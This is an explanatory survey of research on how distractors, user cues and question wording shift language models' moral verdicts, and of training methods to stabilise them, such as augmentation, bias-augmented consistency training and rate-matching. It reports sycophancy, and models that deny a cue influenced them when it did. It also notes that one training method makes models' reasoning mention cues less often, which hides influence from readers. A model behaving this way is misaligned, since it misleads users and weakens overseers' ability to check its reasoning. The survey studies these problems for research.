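When the user gave the two reasons in the opposite order, 13–22% of the models' verdicts flipped from recommending the action to advising against it, or the reverse. Spreading the reasons over two messages instead of one flipped 10–24%. These flip rates can't be compared directly with the small-talk result, which is a mean shift. Small talk could have flipped a fair number of verdicts in both directions without moving the average. In the example with 100 cases, a mean shift of 2 points went with a flip rate of 22%.

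Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, at temperature zero, so they didn't measure how often verdicts flip when the conversation stays the same. Some of the flips are presumably noise. But noise can't explain the whole order effect, because all four models leaned towards whichever reason came last when the reasons came in separate messages, and random variation wouldn't consistently favour the later one. When both reasons came in a single message, their order had no significant effect on average.

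The experimenters assigned the order of the reasons, so a reason's position did not show how much it mattered to the person. It might have if people had chosen the order themselves, since they may often save their most pressing reason for last. The reasons were the same in either order, so a model had little basis for changing its advice.

The user's stated view had a smaller average effect. Both Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2–6.5% of the scale's width, and Claude did not move significantly. On individual dilemmas the shift could reach 1.5 points, enough to turn a firm "do it" into "don't". Tennant and colleagues also found that the models often adapted their justifications to the user's view, for example by explaining how the user could go ahead with a clear conscience.

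### Verdicts and lists of reasons

The MORPH-1K benchmark in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* contains 1,000 short stories about moral conflicts. Models are asked to list the morally relevant features of each story instead of giving a verdict. Daniel Kilov and his co-authors gave the stories to eight recent models, with and without irrelevant material. This material was one of Shaw and colleagues' texts placed before the story, details added inside it, or an unrelated chat that came before it.

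The irrelevant material significantly changed the number of features that models listed in 34 of 40 comparisons, which covered eight models and five kinds of material. The content of the lists changed much less. To measure this, the researchers had another model represent each feature as 4,096 numbers, so that features with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other list and averaged the similarity scores, where 1 means identical. The averages for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86.

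They judged whether that similarity was high by comparing it with the similarity between lists for unrelated stories, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. This is a low bar, because two lists about the same family quarrel will usually resemble each other more than either resembles a list about a factory, even if one of them misses something important. However, a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored near or below the bar in several conditions, so the measure can detect severe failures.

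Comparing two lists for the same clean story would have been a better test. If clean reruns also scored about 0.86, the distractors would have had almost no effect on content, whereas a score of 0.95 would have meant that some content was lost. The researchers collected three lists for each clean story but merged them before making any comparison. Their results make it unlikely that the distractors led models to talk about something else entirely, but don't rule out smaller losses.

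### Why the results seem to disagree

Shaw and colleagues found large shifts in verdicts, Tennant and colleagues found almost none from small talk, and MORPH-1K showed stable lists. These results are compatible because the three teams tested different models with different distractors and asked for different kinds of answers.

The largest shifts came from models with three or four billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. GPT-4.1 was much steadier, and the models in the other two studies are newer and stronger still. But size doesn't reliably predict the shift within a family of small models. Negative text lowered the MMAP of the one-billion-parameter Gemma by 13.7 points and that of the four-billion version by only 1.7. In the Llama family, the smaller model lost 3.0 points and the larger one 29.7. The small Llama had less room to drop because it was already close to chance,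 following the rules only 65% of the time to begin with.

The distractors also differed in strength. Shaw and colleagues' texts averaged 941 characters and the Norm Bank questions 57, so a model read an anecdote about 16 times as long as the question it had to answer. On MoralChoice, the word "Later" joined the anecdote to the case, which made the bad experience part of the decision-maker's day. Qwen treated it that way when its reasoning was switched on, and in one case suggested that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and so affect what he would do. Mood can help predict what someone will do, but it is a bad basis for deciding what he should do. A single remark about the weather, made after the model has already discussed the dilemma, contains much less that the model could treat as relevant.

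Distractor strength can't explain the stability in MORPH-1K, because some of its stories came with the same texts. The stronger models and the task may both be part of the explanation. A model can list the same considerations every time but weigh them differently. For example, it might note that the colleague took credit and that the junior lost recognition whether or not the story mentions the bins, but call the act "wrong" with probability 0.80 in one case and 0.92 in the other. Shaw and colleagues found something similar on the Reddit posts. The moral themes in the models' explanations, such as harm and fairness, typically changed by less than 2%, even though some verdicts changed a lot.

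Researchers could easily find out how much each difference matters by giving the models from MORPH-1K the same texts and asking for verdicts. Until they do, a developer shouldn't take stable lists of reasons as evidence of stable verdicts.

### Pushing in both directions

Unlike the distractors described so far, cues favor a particular answer. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked each question without a cue, with a cue towards one option, and with a matching cue towards the other. A typical cue is a sentence in which the user says which group he would prefer to save. They tested models from five families on three sets of questions. The triage questions ask which of two groups to save from death, DailyDilemmas covers everyday moral conflicts, and BBQ tests for stereotypes about age and income.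 The BBQ results are therefore only indirectly about moral judgment.

They also reran the questions without any cue, which gives a proper noise floor.

| Questions | Average shift with a cue | Average shift between two runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

The cues therefore moved choices 5 to 14 times as much as rerunning the prompt did. The five model families included large models such as GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

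Testing cues in both directions reveals effects that a single cue would miss. When DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and six old people, it normally saved the larger group. After a cue that favoured the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. Among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% in triage and 10.5% in BBQ backfired like this, against 0.2% in DailyDilemmas. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often treated the cue as pressure to discriminate and overcorrected. In roughly 40% of the triage and BBQ conditions where a model had no detectable preference to begin with, and so would have passed an ordinary test for bias, cues shifted its choices more easily in one direction than the other.

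Asking a model whether a cue affected it cannot replace measuring the effect. Blandfort and colleagues asked models this question after a sample of their choices. In 78% of the significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

### Changing the wording of the question

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) kept each dilemma the same but negated the proposed action. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and collected 30 answers for each wording. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability. The model must agree or disagree that he should rob a store or, in the second version, that he should *not* rob it. Agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second counted as endorsing the robbery.

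Across the dilemmas, four small open models endorsed the proposed action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". They mostly disagreed with the proposal under either wording, agreeing with 24% of the positive proposals and 23% of the negative ones, and disagreeing with a negative proposal counted as endorsing the action. The commercial models' endorsement changed less, rising from 25% to 34% among the American ones and falling from 37% to 21% among the Chinese ones.

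The scoring exaggerates the effect. When people read a sample of 198 answers, they found that 38% of those scored as endorsements did not endorse the act. Often the model had disagreed with "should not" and then written an explanation opposing the act. The error was worst for the small open models, which had the most striking results. Still, all 16 models varied more between wordings than Elkins and Chun's simulations of pure sampling noise did.

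Formatting can have an even larger effect. Tennant and colleagues cite three earlier papers, including Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg's *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* (2025), for the finding that superficial formatting changes can flip up to 98% of verdicts. Shaw and colleagues list the same paper among studies that change the order, wording or labels of the answers. The 98% is a worst case. A model that always picked option A, regardless of content, would flip every verdict when the options were swapped.

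Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, who compiled the Reddit posts that Shaw and colleagues used, studied several such changes together in *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026). They altered the forum posts' surface wording, point of view and persuasive content, as well as the procedure for asking the model. Blandfort and colleagues regard the results as further evidence that moral judgments depend on presentation.

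### Thinking first, and being told to ignore it

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which often reduces the effect of irrelevant context. Shaw and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 50 of the clear-cut situations, and negative text lowered its MMAP by 7.4 points with reasoning off and by 1.2 points with it on. Elkins and Chun measured the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across wordings. The gap was 0.47 for the version of Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 0.20 for the version with it.

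Blandfort and colleagues found a less uniform pattern. In the triage questions, reasoning reduced the effect of emotional appeals, user preferences and role-play by 65% on average. But it more than tripled the effect of three worked examples whose answers all favoured one group, and it did the same in BBQ. The models' reasoning shows that this happened because they treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule that the user wanted them to follow. That would be right for most tasks, since people usually give examples because they want more of the same, but it is a poor way to decide whose life to save.

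Shaw and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore irrelevant circumstances, with mixed results. In the clear-cut situations, the instruction reduced the damage from negative text from 11.9 points of MMAP to 1.8 for Qwen. But the damage grew from 1.7 points to 2.8 for Gemma, and from 29.7 to 31.1 for Llama, the most affected model. Since developers can't rely on a prompt instruction, they have good reason to try changing the model itself.

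## Augmenting the training data with altered cases

The simplest way to change the model is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training cases with labels that the developer chooses. She starts with a case that people have already labelled, such as the one about the colleague and the report, which is labelled "wrong". She adds the smelly bins to one copy, a pleasant anecdote to another and a remark about the weather to a third, and gives all three the same label as the original. Then she fine-tunes the model on the original and the copies.

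If there are N cases and each has K versions, counting the clean prompt, the loss is

L = −(1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ with zₖ),

where xᵢ is a case, yᵢ is its label and zₖ is a setting of the nuisance feature. This is ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the versions. Like any fine-tuning loss, it rewards the right answer on each version but never compares the versions.

Augmentation can still narrow the gap between versions, because a shift towards the wrong label raises the loss more than an equal shift towards the right one lowers it. In the running example, the smell of the bins multiplies the odds of "wrong" by 2.875, which lowers the loss on that prompt by 0.14. Suppose the right answer to another case is "acceptable", and the model gives it a probability of 0.80. The same shift in odds cuts this to 0.58 and raises the loss by 0.32. The total loss over the two cases is therefore lower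 if the model ignores the smell. This works only if the developer includes the smell in cases with each label.

### Labels for disputed cases

She first has to decide which label to use when people disagree about the verdict. If eight in ten raters say "wrong" and she uses the majority's answer, training would push the probability of "wrong" towards 1 on every version, and the model would become certain about a case that divides people.

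The developer could also drop the case. Ohashi, Nakagawa and Iyatomi (2024), in *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement*, had a language model label new moral sentences and discarded those labeled "indistinguishable". This probably removes many bad labels, but it would also remove some of her most useful examples, because a distractor flips a verdict most easily in a borderline case.

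A third option is to keep the disagreement. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on the moral judgments in Norm Bank, and an improved version called Delphi+. In training Delphi+, the researchers kept duplicate questions with different annotators' answers. If eight copies of a prompt say "wrong" and two say "acceptable", the average loss is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p),

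which is lowest when p, the probability of "wrong", is exactly 0.80. At 0.80 the loss is 0.500, and at 0.92, where the bins push it, the loss is 0.572. With the single label "wrong", the smell reduced the loss on this case, but with the raters' split it increases it. If the developer uses the same split for the clean and wrapped prompts, both have the same target and the model can stay unsure.

Delphi+ showed less social bias than Delphi, but its training data also included new questions about identities such as race and gender, so the duplicate answers may not have contributed to the improvement.

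Raters may split between "wrong" and "acceptable" because they firmly disagree or because they are all unsure. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people about 300 scenarios and let them answer "blame", "neutral" or "support", which helps to distinguish firm disagreement from uncertainty.

### Which distractors, and where to put them

A model trained only on cases with altered smells may learn to ignore only smells. Research on moral dilemmas offers some evidence that stability against one irrelevant detail doesn't guarantee stability against another, although it used reinforcement learning, not augmentation. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a model for arguing well about dilemmas, which made its verdicts more consistent under reordering. Two variants of the training matched this gain but showed more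 sycophancy.

The best evidence for using many families of distractors comes from another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of kinds of edit in it from one (insertions) to six. The models' accuracy on a different dataset rose. The edits changed the right answer, whereas a distractor shouldn't, so the result may not apply to distractors. Still, a developer who plans to write a hundred distractors should probably write ten from each of ten families instead of a hundred about smells.

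A language model can write many of the altered copies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give a prompt for this in *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, where they used it to test models. They tell the model to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as sunny weather to rainy, to leave every relationship, intention and outcome alone, and to alter no more than about 10% of the text. Such edits are much milder than the long anecdotes that Shaw and colleagues used, so the developer needs both kinds of change. She also has to check the copies, since the model may change something morally relevant.

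She should also vary the position of the distractor. If it always comes first, the model may learn to disregard the first paragraph, where some users will put the junior's request. The distractor can go before the case, between two of its sentences or after it. In a chat, it can also go in an earlier message.

### Balancing distractors across labels

Suppose the developer has 1,000 cases, half labelled "wrong" and half "acceptable". She asks a language model to write a fitting background for each one. The model tends to write unpleasant backgrounds for grim acts, so 80% of the "wrong" cases and 20% of the "acceptable" ones end up containing unpleasant text.

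| Dataset | Text | Labelled "wrong" | Labelled "acceptable" | Share "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Unpleasant | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Unbalanced | None | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Crossed | Unpleasant | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Crossed | None | 500 | 500 | 50% |

In the unbalanced dataset, a model can get 80% of the answers right from the background alone, and a model that also reads the cases can still lower its loss by using the background. Suppose the facts of a case alone support a 0.45 probability that the answer is "wrong". Unpleasant text is four times as common with "wrong" as with "acceptable", so its presence multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to 0.77. Its absence divides the odds by four and lowers the probability to 0.17. Training on this dataset therefore teaches the model to rely on the unpleasant text that the developer wanted it to ignore.

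Crossing every case with every distractor removes the shortcut. The developer makes both versions of each case and keeps the label the same, so unpleasant text is equally common with each label and doesn't help predict the answer. Crossing also prevents the model from learning a separate shortcut for each topic, which it could do if smells were balanced overall but accompanied "wrong" in cases about theft and "acceptable" in cases about promises.

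Full crossing requires a large number of altered cases when there are dozens of distractors. Assigning the distractors at random instead balances them approximately across labels. With 500 cases per label and a coin toss to decide whether each case gets unpleasant text, the shares of "wrong" and "acceptable" cases that get it will typically differ by about three percentage points.

Cues such as the user's stated opinion also need to vary independently of the label. If the user's opinion always contradicts the label, the model can get every answer right by disagreeing with the user. Each case should therefore appear once with a user who thinks the act was wrong and once with a user who sees nothing wrong with it.

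### Facts that should change the verdict

If every added sentence leaves the label unchanged, the model can learn to ignore anything added to a case, including the junior's request, even when the dataset is perfectly crossed. The developer therefore also needs relevant-change pairs, in which a new fact changes the verdict and the label changes to match. Here is a small set built from the running example.

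| Prompt | Added text | Label | Target for P("wrong") if raters split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Wrong | 0.80 |
| 2 | Foul-smelling bins outside the office | Wrong | 0.80 |
| 3 | Fresh bread from the bakery next door | Wrong | 0.80 |
| 4 | The junior had asked him to present it | Acceptable | 0.25 |
| 5 | The request and the bins | Acceptable | 0.25 |
| 6 | The request and the bread | Acceptable | 0.25 |

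A model that always answers "wrong" gets three of the six right. So does a model that judges the colleague wrong when the prompt mentions bins, judges him not wrong when it mentions bread, and gives the same answer to prompts 1 and 4. The model has to use the request to get all six right. The request should be about as long as the distractors and appear in the same range of positions. Otherwise, the model could learn, for example, to use short sentences and ignore long ones.

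The set still has a shortcut, because every case with the request is labeled "acceptable". The developer should add cases in which the colleague threatened the junior's job, so that the request hardly excuses the colleague and the label is again "wrong".

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) used the same design for factual claims. One copy of each training example had an irrelevant sentence added to the evidence and kept its label. Other copies lacked a necessary piece of evidence and were labeled unsupported. The researchers trained on all of them with ordinary cross-entropy.

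Developers can take many altered moral cases from *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which provides 578,000 short contexts that make 115,000 everyday actions more or less acceptable. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass. Human raters judged 85.9% of a sample of the contexts valid, so roughly one in seven would teach the model something wrong. The developer also still has to collect verdicts, because the dataset records only whether a context makes an action better or worse, and a context can make an action slightly less bad without making it acceptable.

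### What edited film reviews taught researchers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) popularized editing examples to change their labels in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A simple classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly labeled 80% of original test reviews but only 51% of edited ones, no better than guessing. When trained on both kinds, it correctly labeled 84% of the original reviews and 87% of the edited ones.

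The classifier had learned that "horror" signals a bad review and "romantic" a good one. When the editors revised reviews to reverse their labels, they left these words alone because they weren't what made a review positive or negative. Each word then appeared with both labels and stopped predicting either, without anyone having to list the irrelevant words.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated the editing by replacing important words with their opposites. In Amazon book reviews, "free" was a sign of a negative review, as in "This was a free book that sounded boring to me." Changing "boring" to "interesting" and reversing the label creates a positive review that also contains "free." When a person supplied a list of 50 important words, the method was about as accurate as training on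 1,700 reviews edited by hand.

Later results were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that edited sentence pairs helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust. Joshi and He offer a convincing explanation. When editors change only one kind of relevant feature, the model treats the others as irrelevant. A model trained on examples with inserted words got 79% right on new insertions, against 75% for a model trained on ordinary data, but on edits that added or removed a negation it got 55%, against 69%. Joshi and He also proved, for a simplified linear model, that editing only some relevant features is worse than no augmentation when those features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

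Relevant-change pairs can harm moral training if they are too uniform. If they all concern consent, for example, the model may become less sensitive to threats, injuries and broken promises. Freer rewriting may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger and more natural edits to reviews, and in some settings its automatically generated examples worked better than hand-edited ones.

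### Training a model to disregard the user's opinion

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, varied the cues in augmented training data. They turned examples from 17 public language datasets into claims, such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". Each prompt gave a made-up professor's opinion of a claim and asked the model whether it agreed with the claim. They independently randomized whether the claim was true, whether the professor agreed with it and which answer option came first, so the professor's opinion did not predict the right answer.

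They also removed claims that the model got wrong when no opinion was present. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn that its truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion, and may learn to answer at random. A model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically after training without this filter, but when trained with it, the model rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time, even when the user endorsed them.

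On survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research that have no agreed answer, the training also made models repeat the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often, depending on the model. These questions are closer to moral judgment than arithmetic is, but the researchers measured agreement with the user, not verdicts on acts. The benefit was smaller on the philosophy and politics questions, whose format differed more from the single template used in training. This is another reason to vary the position and wording of cues.

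There are two problems with the test on sums. The first is that the right answer was always "disagree", so a model that rejected every sum would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test correct sums. The second is that the training data allowed a shortcut. True claims had the form "X is Y" and false ones "X is not Y", so a model could get most of the answers right by checking for "is not". The sums don't contain those words, so a model using this shortcut would agree with all of them, as the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did. Wei and colleagues suggest that it was too small to tell true claims from false ones, but the shortcut may also be part of the explanation. It shows how easily a dataset can balance one feature while leaving another that predicts the answer.

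### Augmentation on moral data

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on moral cases with and without irrelevant anecdotes and then measures its flip rate. The closest work on an ethics dataset changes morally relevant details instead. Ohashi and colleagues started with pairs of Japanese sentences such as "I give the baby medicine to drink" and "I give the baby alcohol to drink". They blanked out the part that differed and had GPT-3.5 fill the gap with three acceptable and three unacceptable alternatives. GPT-3.5 then labelled the resulting sentences, and the researchers discarded any that were unclear or repeated. This expanded the training set from 13,975 sentences to 31,184.

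A small language model trained on the larger set judged 86.6% of test sentences correctly, up from 85.0%. Paraphrasing the original sentences and keeping their labels gave 85.9%, so new facts with new labels helped slightly more than new wordings. The study measured only accuracy and included no distractors, so it doesn't show whether the model became more stable.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

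Labels are expensive, so a developer may be tempted to get them from a stronger model that already answers consistently. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this for factual questions. GPT-4 wrote four paraphrases of each question, answered each one and shortened its answers to a word or two. The researchers then gave it these short answers as a list of options, along with the original correct answer, and it chose one for each paraphrase. They fine-tuned smaller Llama models on the results.

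The consistency score measured how strongly a separate model judged that one answer implied another. Fine-tuning with Chain of Guidance raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 0.216 to 0.531, but ordinary fine-tuning without it raised the score to 0.501, so the procedure accounted for little of the gain. When fine-tuning adjusted far fewer parameters, the score rose to 0.236 without the procedure and 0.270 with it. Using four paraphrases worked better than using two. The fine-tuned models also got noticeably worse at school mathematics problems.

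Factual questions have a correct answer among the options, but moral questions often have no answer key, so the stronger model's opinion becomes the label. The smaller model then learns that opinion along with the consistency. If GPT-4 judges the colleague too harshly, the smaller model will too, whether or not the case mentions the bins.

A developer who uses another model's judgments as training targets might copy its mistakes by accident. GPT-4 Turbo judged 94% of Ohashi and colleagues' test sentences correctly, but only 84% of those that required knowledge of Japanese culture. It accepted taking a potted plant to someone in hospital, which is labelled unacceptable in the Japanese data, and objected to a losing baseball team taking sand home from the field, which is a high-school custom. The developer can avoid importing another model's views by using answers to the clean prompts from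 the model being trained as the targets, but this keeps any mistakes that model already makes.

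## Training the model to match its own undistracted answers

A developer who wants verdicts to ignore the smelly bins can use consistency training, which means saving the model's answer to the clean prompt and training the model to give that answer when the prompt mentions the bins. Because the clean answer is the reference answer for every other version of the case, nobody has to decide whether the colleague acted wrongly. The method depends on the clean answer being a decent one. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tried seven such methods on models that had learned to misbehave, and the results varied a lot.

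### Sample without the cue, train with it

The best-known method is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* because models tend to invent reasons for an answer that a cue suggested. It has three steps.

1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its whole response, including any reasoning.
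2. Add a cue or a distractor to the prompt, but leave the saved response alone.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response to the wrapped prompt.

If y is a response that the original model wrote to the clean prompt, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(y | wrapped prompt),

summed over the training examples. This is the same cross-entropy as in augmentation, with the model's own answer in place of a human label.

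In the running example, the model calls the colleague's act "wrong" 80% of the time on the clean prompt. Suppose the developer saves many responses sampled at temperature 1, so that each verdict appears about as often as the model's own probabilities imply. About 80% of the saved verdicts will be "wrong" and 20% "acceptable". As with Delphi+ and its split human labels, the loss is then lowest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.80.

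At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so every saved verdict would be "wrong" and training would push the probability of "wrong" towards 1. In the closer case, where the clean prompt gives "wrong" a probability of 0.45, every saved verdict would be "acceptable". Training would then remove the model's doubt along with the influence of the smell. Chua and colleagues used temperature 1, but some later experiments used 0. This does little harm on questions with an answer key, but a lot on dilemmas.

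The number of responses saved per case also matters. If the developer saves only one, the target for this case is just "wrong" or just "acceptable". Over thousands of similar cases, the proportions of the two verdicts will be about right, but a model trained repeatedly on the same examples can memorise the individual verdicts. Saving ten or twenty responses per case is an easy way to reduce this risk.

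The responses should also come from the current version of the model being trained. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five newer models on old answers from GPT-3.5. The results were worse than with each model's own fresh answers, except for one tie on sycophancy.

### The original experiment

Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5, now a very old model, using multiple-choice factual and reasoning questions. In the training cue, a user suggested one of the options. The researchers worded the suggestion in 64 ways, varied its position and picked the suggested option at random, so the suggestion was sometimes right.

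The training set contained 10,000 wrapped prompts paired with clean responses and 10,000 ordinary instructions paired with GPT-3.5's own responses. The ordinary instructions were included because a model that learns to disregard users' suggestions might start to disregard their instructions too. A control model was fine-tuned on clean prompts paired with its own clean responses.

The main measure was the average increase, in percentage points, in how often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt biased it toward that answer.

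| Kind of misleading context | GPT-3.5 | Control | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion, used in training | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Eight other kinds | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Chua and colleagues report these as reductions of 86% and 37%. In both rows, about a third of the improvement also appeared in the control, so some of it came from fine-tuning the model on its own answers, regardless of cues. The remaining effect is still large for a method that doesn't need correct answers to train on.

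The average reduction on the other eight kinds was 37% when the wording of the suggestion varied in training, and 20% when it didn't. But BCT did not make answers more stable when the researchers paraphrased the question, and it barely reduced the effect of option order in a task where the model compared two pieces of writing. Chua and colleagues point out that BCT needs an unbiased version of the prompt, and options always come in some order.

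Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. It fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on unusual tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake. For example, someone who asks for an exact copy of a misspelled sentence presumably wants the misspellings kept.

### Comparing the probabilities directly

When the verdict is a single word and the developer can read its probability, she doesn't need to sample. She can measure how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and train the model to shrink it. If q is the probability of "wrong" on the clean prompt and p the probability on the wrapped one,

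KL(q || p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For the bins, this is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.92) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.08) = −0.112 + 0.183,

or about 0.071 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities match, whatever they are.

BCT with enough samples at temperature 1 aims at the same thing. Its average loss on the verdict is 0.572 when the wrapped prompt gives a probability of 0.92, and 0.500 when it gives the ideal 0.80. Apart from rounding, the difference between those losses is the KL divergence. Reading the probabilities directly only removes the sampling noise.

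The divergence also concentrates training on borderline cases, with little effect on obvious ones. If the smell shifts the odds by the same amount as in the running example, a clean probability of 0.45 gives a divergence of 0.137 nats, nearly twice that example's value, while a clean probability of 0.99 gives 0.004 nats.

This calculation is difficult to apply to models that reason before they answer. By the time such a model reaches the verdict, its reasoning has usually settled on one side, so the probability of the next word is close to 0 or 1. The 0.80 appears only as a frequency across many complete responses. A developer can estimate it by sampling responses and counting the verdicts, but she can't adjust it directly as she could a single word's probability.

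### Rewarding the right frequency

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) handles this with reinforcement learning. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, have the model answer each version of a prompt many times and record one property of each response. For a moral case, this could be whether the verdict is "wrong". Let p_ref be the frequency of "wrong" on the clean prompt and p the frequency on the wrapped one. Let T be 1 for a response that answers "wrong" and 0 for any other. Each response to the wrapped prompt gets the reward

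r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p).

With the bins, p is 0.92 and p_ref is 0.80.

| Verdict in the response | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | −(0.12)(1 − 0.92) | −0.010 |
| "Acceptable" | −(0.12)(0 − 0.92) | +0.110 |

The rare "acceptable" responses get a sizeable reward and the common "wrong" ones get a small penalty, so "acceptable" becomes more frequent. If training overshoots and the frequency of "wrong" falls to 0.70, the signs reverse, and "wrong" gets a reward of 0.030 while "acceptable" gets a penalty of 0.070. When the frequency of "wrong" is 0.80, every response gets a reward of zero.

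RMCT suits dilemmas in which the model should remain uncertain. If the developer instead gave one point for every response that matched the most common clean verdict, the model would receive the most reward by always answering "wrong", even though it had judged the act acceptable a fifth of the time before training. Under RMCT, the model gains nothing by becoming more certain than it was on the clean prompt. If its clean verdicts were evenly split, an even split on the wrapped prompt receives zero reward.

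The frequencies must be accurate enough to detect the gap. With eight responses to each prompt, the standard error of the difference between the two frequencies would be about 0.17, which is larger than the 0.12 gap that the bins produce. With 128 responses, the number Imran and colleagues used, it is about 0.04.

The model could still learn to give the same answer every time, because Imran and colleagues measure the clean frequency during training, when it can change. If the clean and distracted frequencies both rise to 1, they match and the rewards fall to zero. A penalty for straying from the original model discourages this. The paper also describes an optional anchor, which rewards responses to the clean prompt for keeping the clean frequency at its starting value. If the clean frequency of "wrong" drifted from 0.80 to 0.90, an "acceptable" response to the clean prompt would earn 0.090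 and a "wrong" one would lose 0.010, before any weighting. Imran and colleagues left the anchor out of their experiments because the cue pointed to a randomly chosen incorrect option, and the clean prompt gave no hint of which one. Moral verdicts lack this protection because "wrong" is the same answer in every case, so a developer should probably use the anchor.

RMCT can also work without a clean prompt. In the earlier example of option order, the model answered "wrong" 90% of the time when that answer was option A and 70% when it was option B. Neither order is a clean prompt, but the developer can use the average, 80%, as the target for both. For verdicts on a scale, she applies the reward to each point separately and adds up the results. Matching the average score wouldn't be enough, because a model that always answers 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that answers 1 half the time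 and 5 the other half.

### Sixty-four examples against two thousand

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, again using factual questions. In the training prompts, the user gave an argument for a wrong option and attributed it to someone else. The tests used that cue and five others: a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact about one option, a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation, worked examples with wrong answers, and worked examples in which a black square marked the right option until the final question. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, on which none of the models scored above about 18% without a cue.

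BCT used 2,048 examples and 2,048 general instructions. RMCT used 64 examples, each with 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped prompt, for a total of 16,384 responses. RMCT therefore needs far fewer examples but much more computing.

This could be a good trade for moral training, because computing is often cheaper than finding people to confirm that a distractor is irrelevant to a case. With fourteen raters per pair, checking 64 pairs takes 896 judgments and checking 2,048 takes 28,672.

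On the cue used in training, both methods significantly reduced how often the models switched to the suggested answer, and BCT reduced it more. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With gpt-oss-20b, RMCT reduced switching on average and BCT didn't, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stick to the planted answer. RMCT's advantage may be partly an artefact in some models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) later compared four methods in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* and traced much of the advantage in a small Gemma model to a preference for the letter D.

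### What happens to the reasoning

The more important difference was in the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Imran and colleagues counted how often a model's response mentioned the cue when the model switched to the suggested answer. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often, both for the training cue and on average across the other five. After RMCT, mentions didn't fall significantly for any of the other five cues, and their average rose for gpt-oss-20b, although that model did mention the training cue less often.

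This is because BCT trains the model on a response it wrote to a prompt without the cue. That response never refers to the cue, so any reference to it during training raises the loss. RMCT's reward, by contrast, depends only on the final answer.

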